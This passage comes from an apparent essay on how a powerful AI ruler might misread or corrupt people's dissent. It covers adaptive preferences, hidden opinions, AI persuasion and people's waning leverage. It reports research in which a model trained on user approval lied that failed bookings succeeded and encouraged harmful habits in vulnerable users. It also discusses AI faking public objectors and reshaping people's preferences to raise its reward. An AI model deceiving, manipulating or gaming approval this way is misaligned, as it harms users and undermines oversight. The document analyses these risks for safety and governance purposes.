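Anderson's argument holds up best where it requires least of the dissenters, who can run away or refuse to work on certain terms without winning a debate. If families kept leaving the new town to camp in the ruins of the old one, the ruler would have evidence against the move even if none of them could explain why they went. And if fair rules are those that everyone can accept, as Anderson believes, the ruler can't accept them on people's behalf, however much cleverer it is. This gives people special authority on how the ruler may treat them, but not on engineering or medicine.

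The masters also profited from their mistake, whereas a ruler that tried only to do good would have no such financial interest. Anderson could reply that power itself produces the bias. Condorcet, for example, owned no plantation but still misjudged people who had far less power than he did and could not answer back.

For that answer to apply to a machine, the machine would need something like wants, meaning aims that can diverge from what is right for people, such as finishing projects it has started or maintaining a record of successful decisions. Those aims would also have to influence its moral beliefs, so that it examined convenient conclusions less carefully than inconvenient ones. Power alone does not create either condition. A program that calculates taxes may affect millions of people and still have no tendency to excuse itself. But training could create both conditions. If designers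 rewarded a ruler for plans it judged successful, they would be rewarding it for judging its own plans favorably.

A machine could also acquire the bias of the powerful without having interests of its own. An AI trained on the respectable books of 1750 would probably have found slavery acceptable, because most of their writers did. The bias would come from the data, and unaccountable power would only prevent people from correcting it.

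Condorcet's inconsistency suggests that people could look for self-serving bias in a ruler by comparing its judgments in similar cases where it does and does not have something to gain. Suppose it finds that moving would be good for 95% of the towns whose land it wants for its own computers, but for only 70% of similar towns whose land it doesn't want. Unless something else explained the difference, people would have reason to distrust its verdict on the valley if it wanted the valley's land. The comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both groups equally, such as a belief learned from old books that attachment to graves is superstition.

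## Silence that does not mean satisfaction

Enslaved people who escaped or rebelled made their opposition to slavery clear, but many people with good reason to object say nothing, and a ruler that waited for complaints would miss their discontent. Silence is evidence of contentment only if contented people are more likely to keep quiet than discontented ones. If 95% of the valley's contented residents and 90% of its discontented ones say nothing, a resident's silence favours contentment by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

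Even when complaining would work and nobody has tampered with what people want, they can stay silent for two different reasons. Some have come to want only what they can get, so they have no complaints, while others know what they want but hide it.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox can't reach the ripe grapes high on a trellis, so he declares that they are too green. The philosopher Jon Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, uses the fox to question the idea that a fair arrangement is whichever one best satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person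 has adjusted to poor options, so that they no longer want what is out of reach.

People can also adjust their wants deliberately, as Stoics and Buddhists do when they train themselves to want less. Elster sees this as a rational way to plan one's character, whereas the fox's preference changed without his noticing. The chapter opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had not lost his desire through an illusion about the grapes.

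Suppose the valley has never had a doctor. One resident says doctors do more harm than good. Another says she would welcome one but has taught herself not to mind. Neither is asking for a doctor, and both might benefit from one, but only the second has accurately told the ruler what she lacks.

### Deprivation without complaint

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen describes how deprived people come to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what seems impossible, which saves them from constant disappointment. He thinks severe inequalities often last because the people they disadvantage accept them as legitimate. He argues that treating a lack of protest as evidence that there is no inequality can therefore be a serious error.

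Sen's evidence of hidden inequality includes survival rates. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care, yet India had only about 93 women for every 100 men. If it had matched Africa's average of 102, it would have had about 30 million more women.

Low expectations can also make deprivation worse. In Sen's account, members of a household gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests in how they divide the gains. Other things being equal, he expects a member who values her own well-being less to get a worse deal. A ruler would repeat this on a larger scale if it gave clinics to the towns that asked most insistently, because a town that had learned to live without a doctor would ask for little.

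In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Martha Nussbaum (2000) describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They knew no other way of life and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they began protesting to the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now." A ruler that surveyed the village before the programme would have recorded few complaints about the water.

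### What the health surveys show

Sen's most striking example is a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were generally among the poorest people in rural Bengal, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. The survey recorded only what people said about their health, so it can't show how large the real difference was.

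Sen found a similar pattern when he compared Indian states. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, quote him as saying that Kerala had the highest literacy and longest lives of any state but also, by a wide margin, the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had short lives, poor schools and medical care, and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Compared disease by disease, Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen's explanation is that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising their illnesses, while others take treatable conditions for a natural part of life. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the states' ranking by reported illness stayed much the same in surveys from the 1950s to 2014.

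There are other possible explanations. People who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases. In one study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues review, the odds of illness were about four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. Easier access to doctors also means more diagnoses.

Comparisons between individuals fit Sen's explanation less well. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, tested it on national surveys. If disadvantage stopped people from noticing illness, Indians with the least schooling should have reported the least illness. Instead, people with no formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting a health problem. Their disadvantages might still have led them to under-report illness, but not enough to hide the gap between them and people with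 more schooling.

Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (*Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, 2023) asked 2,311 Indian adults to judge the same descriptions of ill health. Each person imagined living ten years in the condition described, then said how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. Answers varied with age, religion and state of residence, among other things, but the researchers concluded that differences in how people value health could not explain the inequalities in reported illness. People who were already ill rated the same conditions as worse than healthy people did, the opposite of what we would expect if illness had lowered their standards. But judging a description is easier than noticing a condition in oneself, especially if everyone nearby has it too.

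Medical tests can reveal illnesses that people fail to notice. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's own reports of disease with their diagnostic test results. The reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of the people who had it but didn't report it had probably never been tested.

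The surveys are good evidence that people can be ill without saying so, but weaker evidence that hardship keeps them quiet. A ruler therefore couldn't assume that the poorest people always complain too little. It could measure their blood pressure, but it would have no comparable way to measure what they want.

### People who hide what they want

*Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), explains silence without assuming that anyone's wants have changed. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Hiding their dislike makes the opposition look even weaker, which gives others a reason to stay quiet. A government can therefore seem unshakeable until some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, and then lose its support quickly.

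Suppose ten neighbours in the valley all privately oppose the move, but each will say so only once enough of the others have. The first needs nobody else. The second and third each need two open objectors, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first neighbour objects and nobody joins in, so the ruler sees 10% opposition. Now suppose the second neighbour has a bad day and becomes willing to speak after only one other person. That makes two objectors, which is enough for the third, and then the fourth, until all ten are objecting, even though nobody's opinion of the move has changed.

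Kuran published this theory a few months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. On his account, East Europeans had hidden their dislike of those governments so well that they misled foreign observers, their rulers and one another. People who disliked the government could still think that most of their neighbours were loyal. When pollsters asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, 5% said yes and 76% said it had completely surprised them. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran adds that people dislike falsifying their preferences. This helps explain why so many stop once it seems safe.

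People may hide their dissent even from a kind ruler, because they fear their neighbours' disapproval or doubt that the ruler is as kind as it seems. If the ruler watched them more closely, they might only learn to hide their opinions in more places.

A better approach is to make it safe to answer honestly. In a method called randomised response, each resident tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer "I object" whatever they think, and on tails they tell the truth. Answering "I object" therefore doesn't reveal whether a resident really objects, but the ruler can still estimate how many do. If 70% answer "I object", about 50 percentage points come from residents who tossed heads. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of residents really object.

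The residents would have to believe that the ruler could not see the coin, which may be hard when the ruler is so much more capable than they are. The method also can't detect adaptive preferences, because the resident who thinks doctors do more harm than good would say so in private too.

### Which adapted wants are suspect

Nearly everyone adapts their wants to what is possible, and much of this is harmless. A dancer who takes up teaching after an injury may come to love it and stop missing the stage. A ruler that distrusted every want shaped by circumstances would have few left to trust. Philosophers disagree about what makes some of these wants a poor guide to what people should have.

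Nussbaum uses a list of central capabilities, which are things people must be able to do or be to live a decent life, such as having good health and being safe from assault. Accepting the lack of one of these doesn't show that people can do without it. She rejects the view that all existing preferences count equally, because it would mean that the women in Andhra Pradesh didn't need clean water until they asked for it. She also rejects the view that people's wants are irrelevant to what is good for them, because it is too disdainful of their experience. Her list requires only that people be able to do these things, so a government must make sure that everyone can eat but may leave a person free to fast.

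The philosopher Serene Khader worries that such judgments can portray oppressed people as mere victims of their cultures. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she treats them as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. On her account, an adaptive preference is bad because it doesn't lead to a flourishing life. A woman who eats last so that her husband will not beat her may be making the best choice open to her. She still goes hungry, so outsiders have a reason to help her get better options, but no reason to think she is incapable of choosing.

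Other philosophers argue that many adapted preferences are fully rational and would rely on each person's own judgment of them. The dancer, for example, is glad to love teaching, whereas the fox might be embarrassed to learn why he dislikes grapes. Another view is that the Andhra Pradesh women had always wanted clean water and just didn't know they could get it. If so, the programme informed them without changing their values.

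A ruler would treat the valley differently depending on which of these accounts it followed. Suppose the residents die five years younger than people elsewhere but say they are content. On Nussbaum's or Khader's account, the ruler should worry about their health even if they don't. If the ruler relied on the residents' own appraisal, it would tell them about the five years and ask whether they were still glad to be content. None of these accounts shows that the town should move, since the ruler could build a clinic in the valley.

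### When "adapted" can dismiss any answer

A ruler that had learned from Sen and Nussbaum would distrust contentment among people with few options. But when the valley's residents object to moving, they are also saying they are content there. The ruler could reply that they love the valley only because they have never been able to afford anything better. It would then be dismissing their objection with an idea that philosophers developed to help notice people who don't complain.

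When the ruler asked ten residents separately, six objected and four approved, which lowered its confidence that the move is good from 90% to 80%. If it had dismissed the six objections as adapted but counted the four approvals, its confidence would have risen to about 98%. Under that rule, no answer could lower its confidence, because only approvals would count.

If the ruler dismissed approvals as well as objections, it would treat both sides alike but still stay at 90% and move the town, just as if it had asked nobody. Finding that a preference is adapted may make it worthless as evidence, but doesn't show what the person would have wanted otherwise.

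The theory itself gives some protection to complaints about the life people already have, because adaptation explains why people put up with bad conditions and can't easily explain why they complain about them. If residents protested about the new town after living there for five years, the ruler could not plausibly say that they had adapted to it. But an objection made before the move looks just like the attachment to their old life that adaptation produces.

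### Testing whether a preference is adapted

One remedy is to give people real alternatives and see whether they keep the preference. Nussbaum points out that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and wouldn't choose to return to their old way of life. They had lived both ways, so their later opinion deserves more trust than their earlier silence. Stockholm's voters had also lived with and without the congestion charge when they voted on it, because the city had switched it off by then.

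The ruler could ask 200 valley residents to try living in the new town. Half would spend a year there while the rest stayed at home, and then they would swap. Afterwards everyone would choose where to live, with both places still open. If most people chose wherever they had lived last, their preferences would mainly reflect their latest surroundings. If 80% of each group chose the valley, recent habit could not explain their choice.

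Lifelong habit could still keep people from complaining, since a year away may not undo forty years of low expectations. The ruler might learn more from people who grew up elsewhere and moved to the valley as adults, although they may have come because they already liked that sort of place. People also need real alternatives before their staying can count as evidence of satisfaction. If a woman is allowed to leave her village but would lose her children by doing so, her staying doesn't show that she prefers life there.

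A ruler could explain away the results of even a good test by saying that the residents had not yet adapted to having a choice. Before the test, it should decide which results would show that the residents' attachment was genuine and how long the test would run. It should also test its supporters in the same way, since residents who welcome the move may have adapted to doing whatever the ruler recommends.

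If no such test is possible, the ruler can respond to a suspected adaptive preference by adding options instead of overriding the preference. If it suspects that the residents have learned to live without a doctor, it can open a clinic in the valley. If it is wrong, the clinic will stand empty, which is a much smaller loss than moving a town that wanted to stay.

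## Dissent when the ruler can change minds

A ruler that keeps hearing complaints about the lack of a doctor can open a clinic or convince the residents that they don't need a doctor. Either would end the complaints. But if the ruler talks people out of complaining, their silence is evidence of its skill at persuasion rather than of how well they live.

A ruler could corrupt dissent by persuading objectors to give up, choosing which objectors other people hear, or producing false objectors who discredit or drown out the real ones. A hostile ruler might do all three, but even a well-meaning one has a reason to persuade objectors to give up.

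### Why a well-meaning ruler might persuade

Suppose the designers judge the ruler by its approval rating. Raising approval by 20 points takes 5 units of effort through better policy but only 1 through persuasion, so the ruler chooses persuasion. If it is 90% sure the move is good, it may see nothing wrong with this and believe it is sparing the residents a pointless quarrel.

The designers could penalise persuasion, but the penalty would have to exceed 4 units for the ruler to prefer better policy, or 8 if they caught only half the cases. They would also have to distinguish persuasion from honest explanation, or they would punish the ruler for giving its reasons.

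In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for this. Even when only 2% of users did so, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

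Users' ratings may not expose the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that risked distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

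### Preferences that an AI can alter

Most methods for training an AI to do what people want treat those wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which the AI can change them. It describes the state of the world, s, and the person's state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes an action a, what happens next follows the rule

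T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ and the person in state of mind θ′. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores what happens. The AI can therefore get a higher score by improving the world or by changing the person who does the scoring.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this and scores it at −100. Once converted, he scores each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so it converts him. Systems that recommend videos or posts have much the same incentive when developers train them to maximise clicks over time.

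Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about an AI that can permanently switch a person from one state of mind to another. If the switch would raise the person's long-run average score, an AI that maximises these running scores will make it, provided it plans far enough ahead. A ruler that planned for decades might treat the residents' present objections as a brief loss in score, outweighed by their later approval.

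Judging everything by the person's original views doesn't solve the problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way, and will convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
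|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any means of winning their final approval |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old views, or hold people to an ambition that makes them miserable |
| The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still permit unwanted influence |
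| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not affect how their views develop | May leave the AI unable to do much |
| The person's at the next step only | Limits what the AI can do, and still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push the person away from that version |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the plan to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

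Influence here means any difference from how the person's views would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This definition is hard to apply to a ruler, because a ruler that did nothing would stop running the water supply, and that would change people's views too. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which wants should count.

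In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond that an AI can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit how it does so. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values, leave them regretting how things went, change their preferences too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. It should also keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

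To limit how much an AI changes a person's preferences, designers compare the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, then cap the difference at any one time and the total over time. The baseline could be the absence of the AI or, for a teaching system, a human tutor.

This is more practical than forbidding all influence, but Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or the size of the budget, and a ruler that could set either would hardly be limited. The budget would also have to apply to each person. If it covered only the average opinion of a town of 10,000, the ruler could convert the 200 people who organise the opposition while shifting the average by at most 2 points. And because the constraint on regret relies on the person's final views, it protects them only if the AI has not shaped those views too much.

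### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

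| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the returning debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

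The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, who were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were inaccurate.

Five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a ruler could talk to people again, and if it wanted to move a town, it would need their agreement only until the old houses were demolished.

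Stealth persuasion has worked much less well than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

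This suggests that a ruler could not change many minds by dropping hints, but covert persuasion sometimes works better. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 40.7% of people chose a product that a chatbot was secretly promoting, about twice the rate expected by chance. A superintelligence might also be much better at hinting than either of these chatbots.

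Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world. A ruler might not face the same obstacle, because it could require people to talk with it before they lodged an objection, or raise a disputed issue whenever they asked about their pensions or their children's schools.

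If the ruler talked to everyone in the valley and opposition fell by 21 points, the share of residents objecting to a bad move would drop from 60% to 39%. An outsider who didn't know about the conversations would mistake that for the 40% who usually object to a good move. A ruler that knew its own effect could correct for it, because it would expect only 19% to object to a good move. But if it kept talking until opposition fell to 30%, opposition would be 30% whether the move was good or bad, and the only evidence left would be how much talking it took.

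The ruler may not need to convert people to weaken their dissent. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that they could make people more confident. A resident who has begun to doubt her own judgment may still dislike the move but stop going to meetings about it.

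### Hidden and false objectors

The ruler can read 10,000 letters about the move, but the residents can't, so they may depend on it to learn what their neighbours think. It could show them genuine letters but pick only those with the silliest objections. People with better objections might then think they were alone and keep quiet, as Kuran thinks East Europeans did.

Choosing what people see can affect them even if nobody argues with them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed.

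An AI can also distort an objection while helping someone write it. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person who values a forest but is short of time, and so asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates the person's position, the authorities receive a comment in that person's name but never learn what he or she thinks.

AI can also pose as members of the public. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses comments from an experiment in which outside researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The experiment ended after an ethical backlash. The accounts took part in ordinary debates, but the same method could fill a public consultation with invented residents.

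Suppose a court reviews the move by picking ten accounts at random from an online consultation. If every account belonged to a real resident and all ten objected, the court's confidence that the move is good should fall from 90% to 13.5%. Now add 40,000 false accounts, half of which object whether the move is good or bad. A random account would then object to a bad move with probability 52% and to a good one with probability 48%. Ten objections would lower the court's confidence only to about 80%.

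False objectors could do even more damage if the court found out about them. Most of the objecting accounts would be fake, so the court might dismiss the real ones too. A well-meaning ruler would have little reason to arrange this, but a system working under it might, if the ruler rewarded that system for keeping opposition down.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A ruler should be able to give people good reasons to change their minds. If a valley is about to flood, a rule against changing people's minds would leave its residents in danger. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them.

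A ban on deception would help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories.

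But an honest AI can still talk people into either side of an open question. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in working out cause and effect to evaluate a policy with an AI agent's help. At four points where experts could reasonably disagree, the agent made the best honest case for an option chosen by coin toss. The specialists, who did not know about the coin toss, went along with the agent 86% of the time. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet 77% repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices.

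The agent gave honest reasons that the specialists could have rejected, so this looks like persuasion by Simon's definition. But their agreement was evidence of how the coin had landed, not of which option was better. If a ruler could talk the residents into either moving or staying, their consent would be just as uninformative.

A method of persuasion passes a stricter test if it would not have worked as well for the opposite conclusion. Showing people a river gauge passes, because a low reading would not alarm them. Giving them 37 claims in 15 minutes probably fails, because they could check any one claim but not all of them, and a clever ruler could find as many for the other side.

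A formula is unlikely to replace this kind of judgment. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics used to describe Bob's conversion can also describe influence that seems desirable. The same numbers could describe a child who hates music lessons at first and later loves them.

### Protecting the evidence

One safeguard is to record what people think, and why, before the ruler replies, and to keep the record where the ruler can't alter it. If 60 of 100 residents object at first and 39 still object after the reply, a court would know that 21 had changed their minds. The court couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether the ruler had corrected 21 mistakes or talked people out of 21 sound objections, but it could check the original reasons. Asking for reasons only afterwards would be much less useful, since people might repeat the ruler's arguments as their own.

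Such a record comes too late if the ruler has been shaping opinion for years through schools and news. A comparison group could reveal some of this influence. Suppose the ruler is barred from communicating with 500 randomly chosen residents. After a year, 40% of them approve of the move, compared with 55% of 500 residents it can talk to. The 15-point gap, give or take about 6, estimates the effect of the ruler's communication, though that effect includes honest teaching as well as manipulation.

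Groups of this size would reveal an effect as large as the open conversation's but not one as small as the stealthy chatbot's. Reliably detecting a 1-point shift would take about 39,000 people in each group, nearly four times the valley's population. The isolated residents would also lose the ruler's advice, and it could still influence them indirectly through their neighbours or its policies. Isolating whole towns would reduce the influence through neighbours but deprive more people of help.

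Designers could judge the ruler only by its approval among people it can't talk to. It would then gain little by persuading everyone else, but it would have a strong incentive to find a way to reach the isolated group.

Slowing the ruler down should help people examine what it tells them. But in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI limited to human speed was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters, who moved opinion by almost 10 points. A superintelligence might also have better arguments, not just more of them. An AI that argued on the residents' behalf could perhaps answer the ruler as fast as the ruler argues.

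Warnings offer some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). They were not enough in the shopping experiment, where more than half of the people told about the chatbot's purpose still chose a product it was promoting.

Another approach is to restrict when the ruler may try to persuade people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. Courts already have such a standard for lawyers, who may argue in front of a jury but may not visit jurors at home, however good their arguments are. A similar rule could require the ruler to make its case for the move in public, with critics present, and then leave the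 residents alone until they had voted. The residents would need to agree on that rule before the ruler could talk them out of it.

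## Leverage when the ruler does not need its subjects

A rule that keeps the ruler away from voters until they vote does little unless someone can make the ruler follow it. Human rulers follow such rules partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight for them. A superintelligent ruler might need none of this, in which case its subjects could not pressure it by refusing.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

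The standard account of how people put pressure on a failing organisation comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes exit as taking one's business elsewhere and voice as complaining while remaining a member or customer. In the 1970 book, loyalty is an attachment that makes people stay and complain when they could leave.

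One of the book's main examples is Nigeria's state railway in the 1960s, which served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance cargo such as peanuts. Hirschman thought this competition made the railway worse, although economists would expect it to force improvement. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. Losing them put little pressure on the managers, because the government covered the railway's losses.

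Hirschman usually imagined decline as an accident that managers would want to fix if they knew about it, so complaints would work mainly by informing them. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) consider a government that has harmed a citizen on purpose. Because the government already knows about the harm, her complaint can work only through leverage.

### When a complaint succeeds

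In their game, the government has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. She can leave, stay silent or complain, and if she complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her. Leaving is worth E to her, complaining lowers her payoff by c, and the government gains L if she stays. Leaving can mean emigrating, moving her savings abroad, working less or voting for another party.

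| What happens | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and gets the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She complains in vain and leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains in vain and stays | −c | 1 + L |

Suppose E is 0.4, c is 0.2 and L is 3. If the government ignored her complaint, she would get 0.2 by leaving or −0.2 by staying, so she would leave. The government would then get 1, but it gets 3 if it gives the benefit back, so it does. She ends up with 0.8, twice what she would have got by leaving without complaining.

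Now suppose L is only 0.5. The government would rather keep the benefit, worth 1, than keep the citizen. She can see this, so she leaves without complaining and gets 0.4.

If E is negative, perhaps because she would lose her home by leaving, she will stay whatever happens. The government gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it would ignore her even if L were enormous, and she therefore doesn't complain. A complaint can succeed only if the citizen would really leave (E above 0) and the government values her more than what it took (L above 1). Even then, if E were 0.9, she would do better to leave at once than to complain and win.

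Clark and colleagues think East Germany shows why a government's need for its people can be hard to see. Most observers thought the communist regime was stable and did not depend much on its citizens. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans had a way out for the first time since 1961, and people who had been quiet for decades began to protest. The regime eventually opened the Berlin Wall. It had needed its citizens all along but could ignore them while they were trapped. This account is compatible with Kuran's explanation that East Germans had been hiding their views from each other.

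People who can't leave may still get their way by bluffing. Suppose L is 3 and everyone complains, whether or not they could leave. If the government thinks a complainer would leave with probability q, ignoring her is worth 1 + 3(1 − q) on average. Giving way is worth 3, so it is the better choice when q is above one third. A ruler that predicts people well would know who was bluffing, so its subjects would lose this protection too.

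Clark and colleagues set aside the question of how people come to act together, so their game probably understates the power of trapped people. A sharp rise in the price of water can set off protests across a whole city because nobody can do without it, and a government that sees the first protests may back down before they spread. But governments back down partly because crowds can overthrow them. A ruler that no crowd could threaten might still learn something from the protest, but it would not need to give in.

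### Taxes, soldiers and officials

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to function. People visibly steer a government through elections, but its need for their labour and cooperation may matter more. This need is easy to overlook because every government so far has had it. The paper warns that AI could remove it step by step, without any AI seizing power.

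A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If AI systems came to do most of the work, they would generate most of the tax revenue, and the government would have more reason to look after data centres than schools.

Human police and soldiers limit what a government can do to its population. They come from that population, so a government that treats it too badly risks a mutiny, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire. Automated forces would not mutiny or refuse orders to fire. AI surveillance might also let the government stop protests before they grew large enough to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. AI that followed a dictator's commands could do that work instead.

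Human officials and judges can also soften a harsh law by using their discretion when they apply it. If AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced the law instead, that discretion would disappear, and the law might become too complicated for people to use without an AI's help.

A superintelligent ruler would start where this process ends. In the game, its L would be close to zero unless it had some other reason to want people around. If people did half of the valley's work, a strike by everyone there against the move would force the ruler to negotiate. If they did only a hundredth of it, they would probably run out of money before the ruler noticed a shortage.

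The legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2026), in *The AI curse*, reaches a similar conclusion about democracy: "Where there is no need, there is no leverage." Holmes thinks people won their rights by making it dangerous to exclude them, and kept those rights because the powerful still needed them as soldiers, workers and customers. On this view, AI could undermine democracy by making elites less dependent on ordinary people, even if ordinary people remained useful.

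People could still have leverage through their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects humans to keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI even as AI takes over more of the economy, which seems reasonable for the next few years. Over a longer period, Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

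*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a shortage of chips or a political backlash could stop the process halfway. This is a good reason to doubt any particular forecast of when people will lose their leverage, but it does not help the residents of the valley, because their ruler already exists.

### The comparison with oil states

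The best available evidence about governments that don't need their taxpayers comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea of the "rentier state" to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. The governments of such states could grow without taxing their citizens, and could use the oil money to buy off some critics and suppress others. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan.

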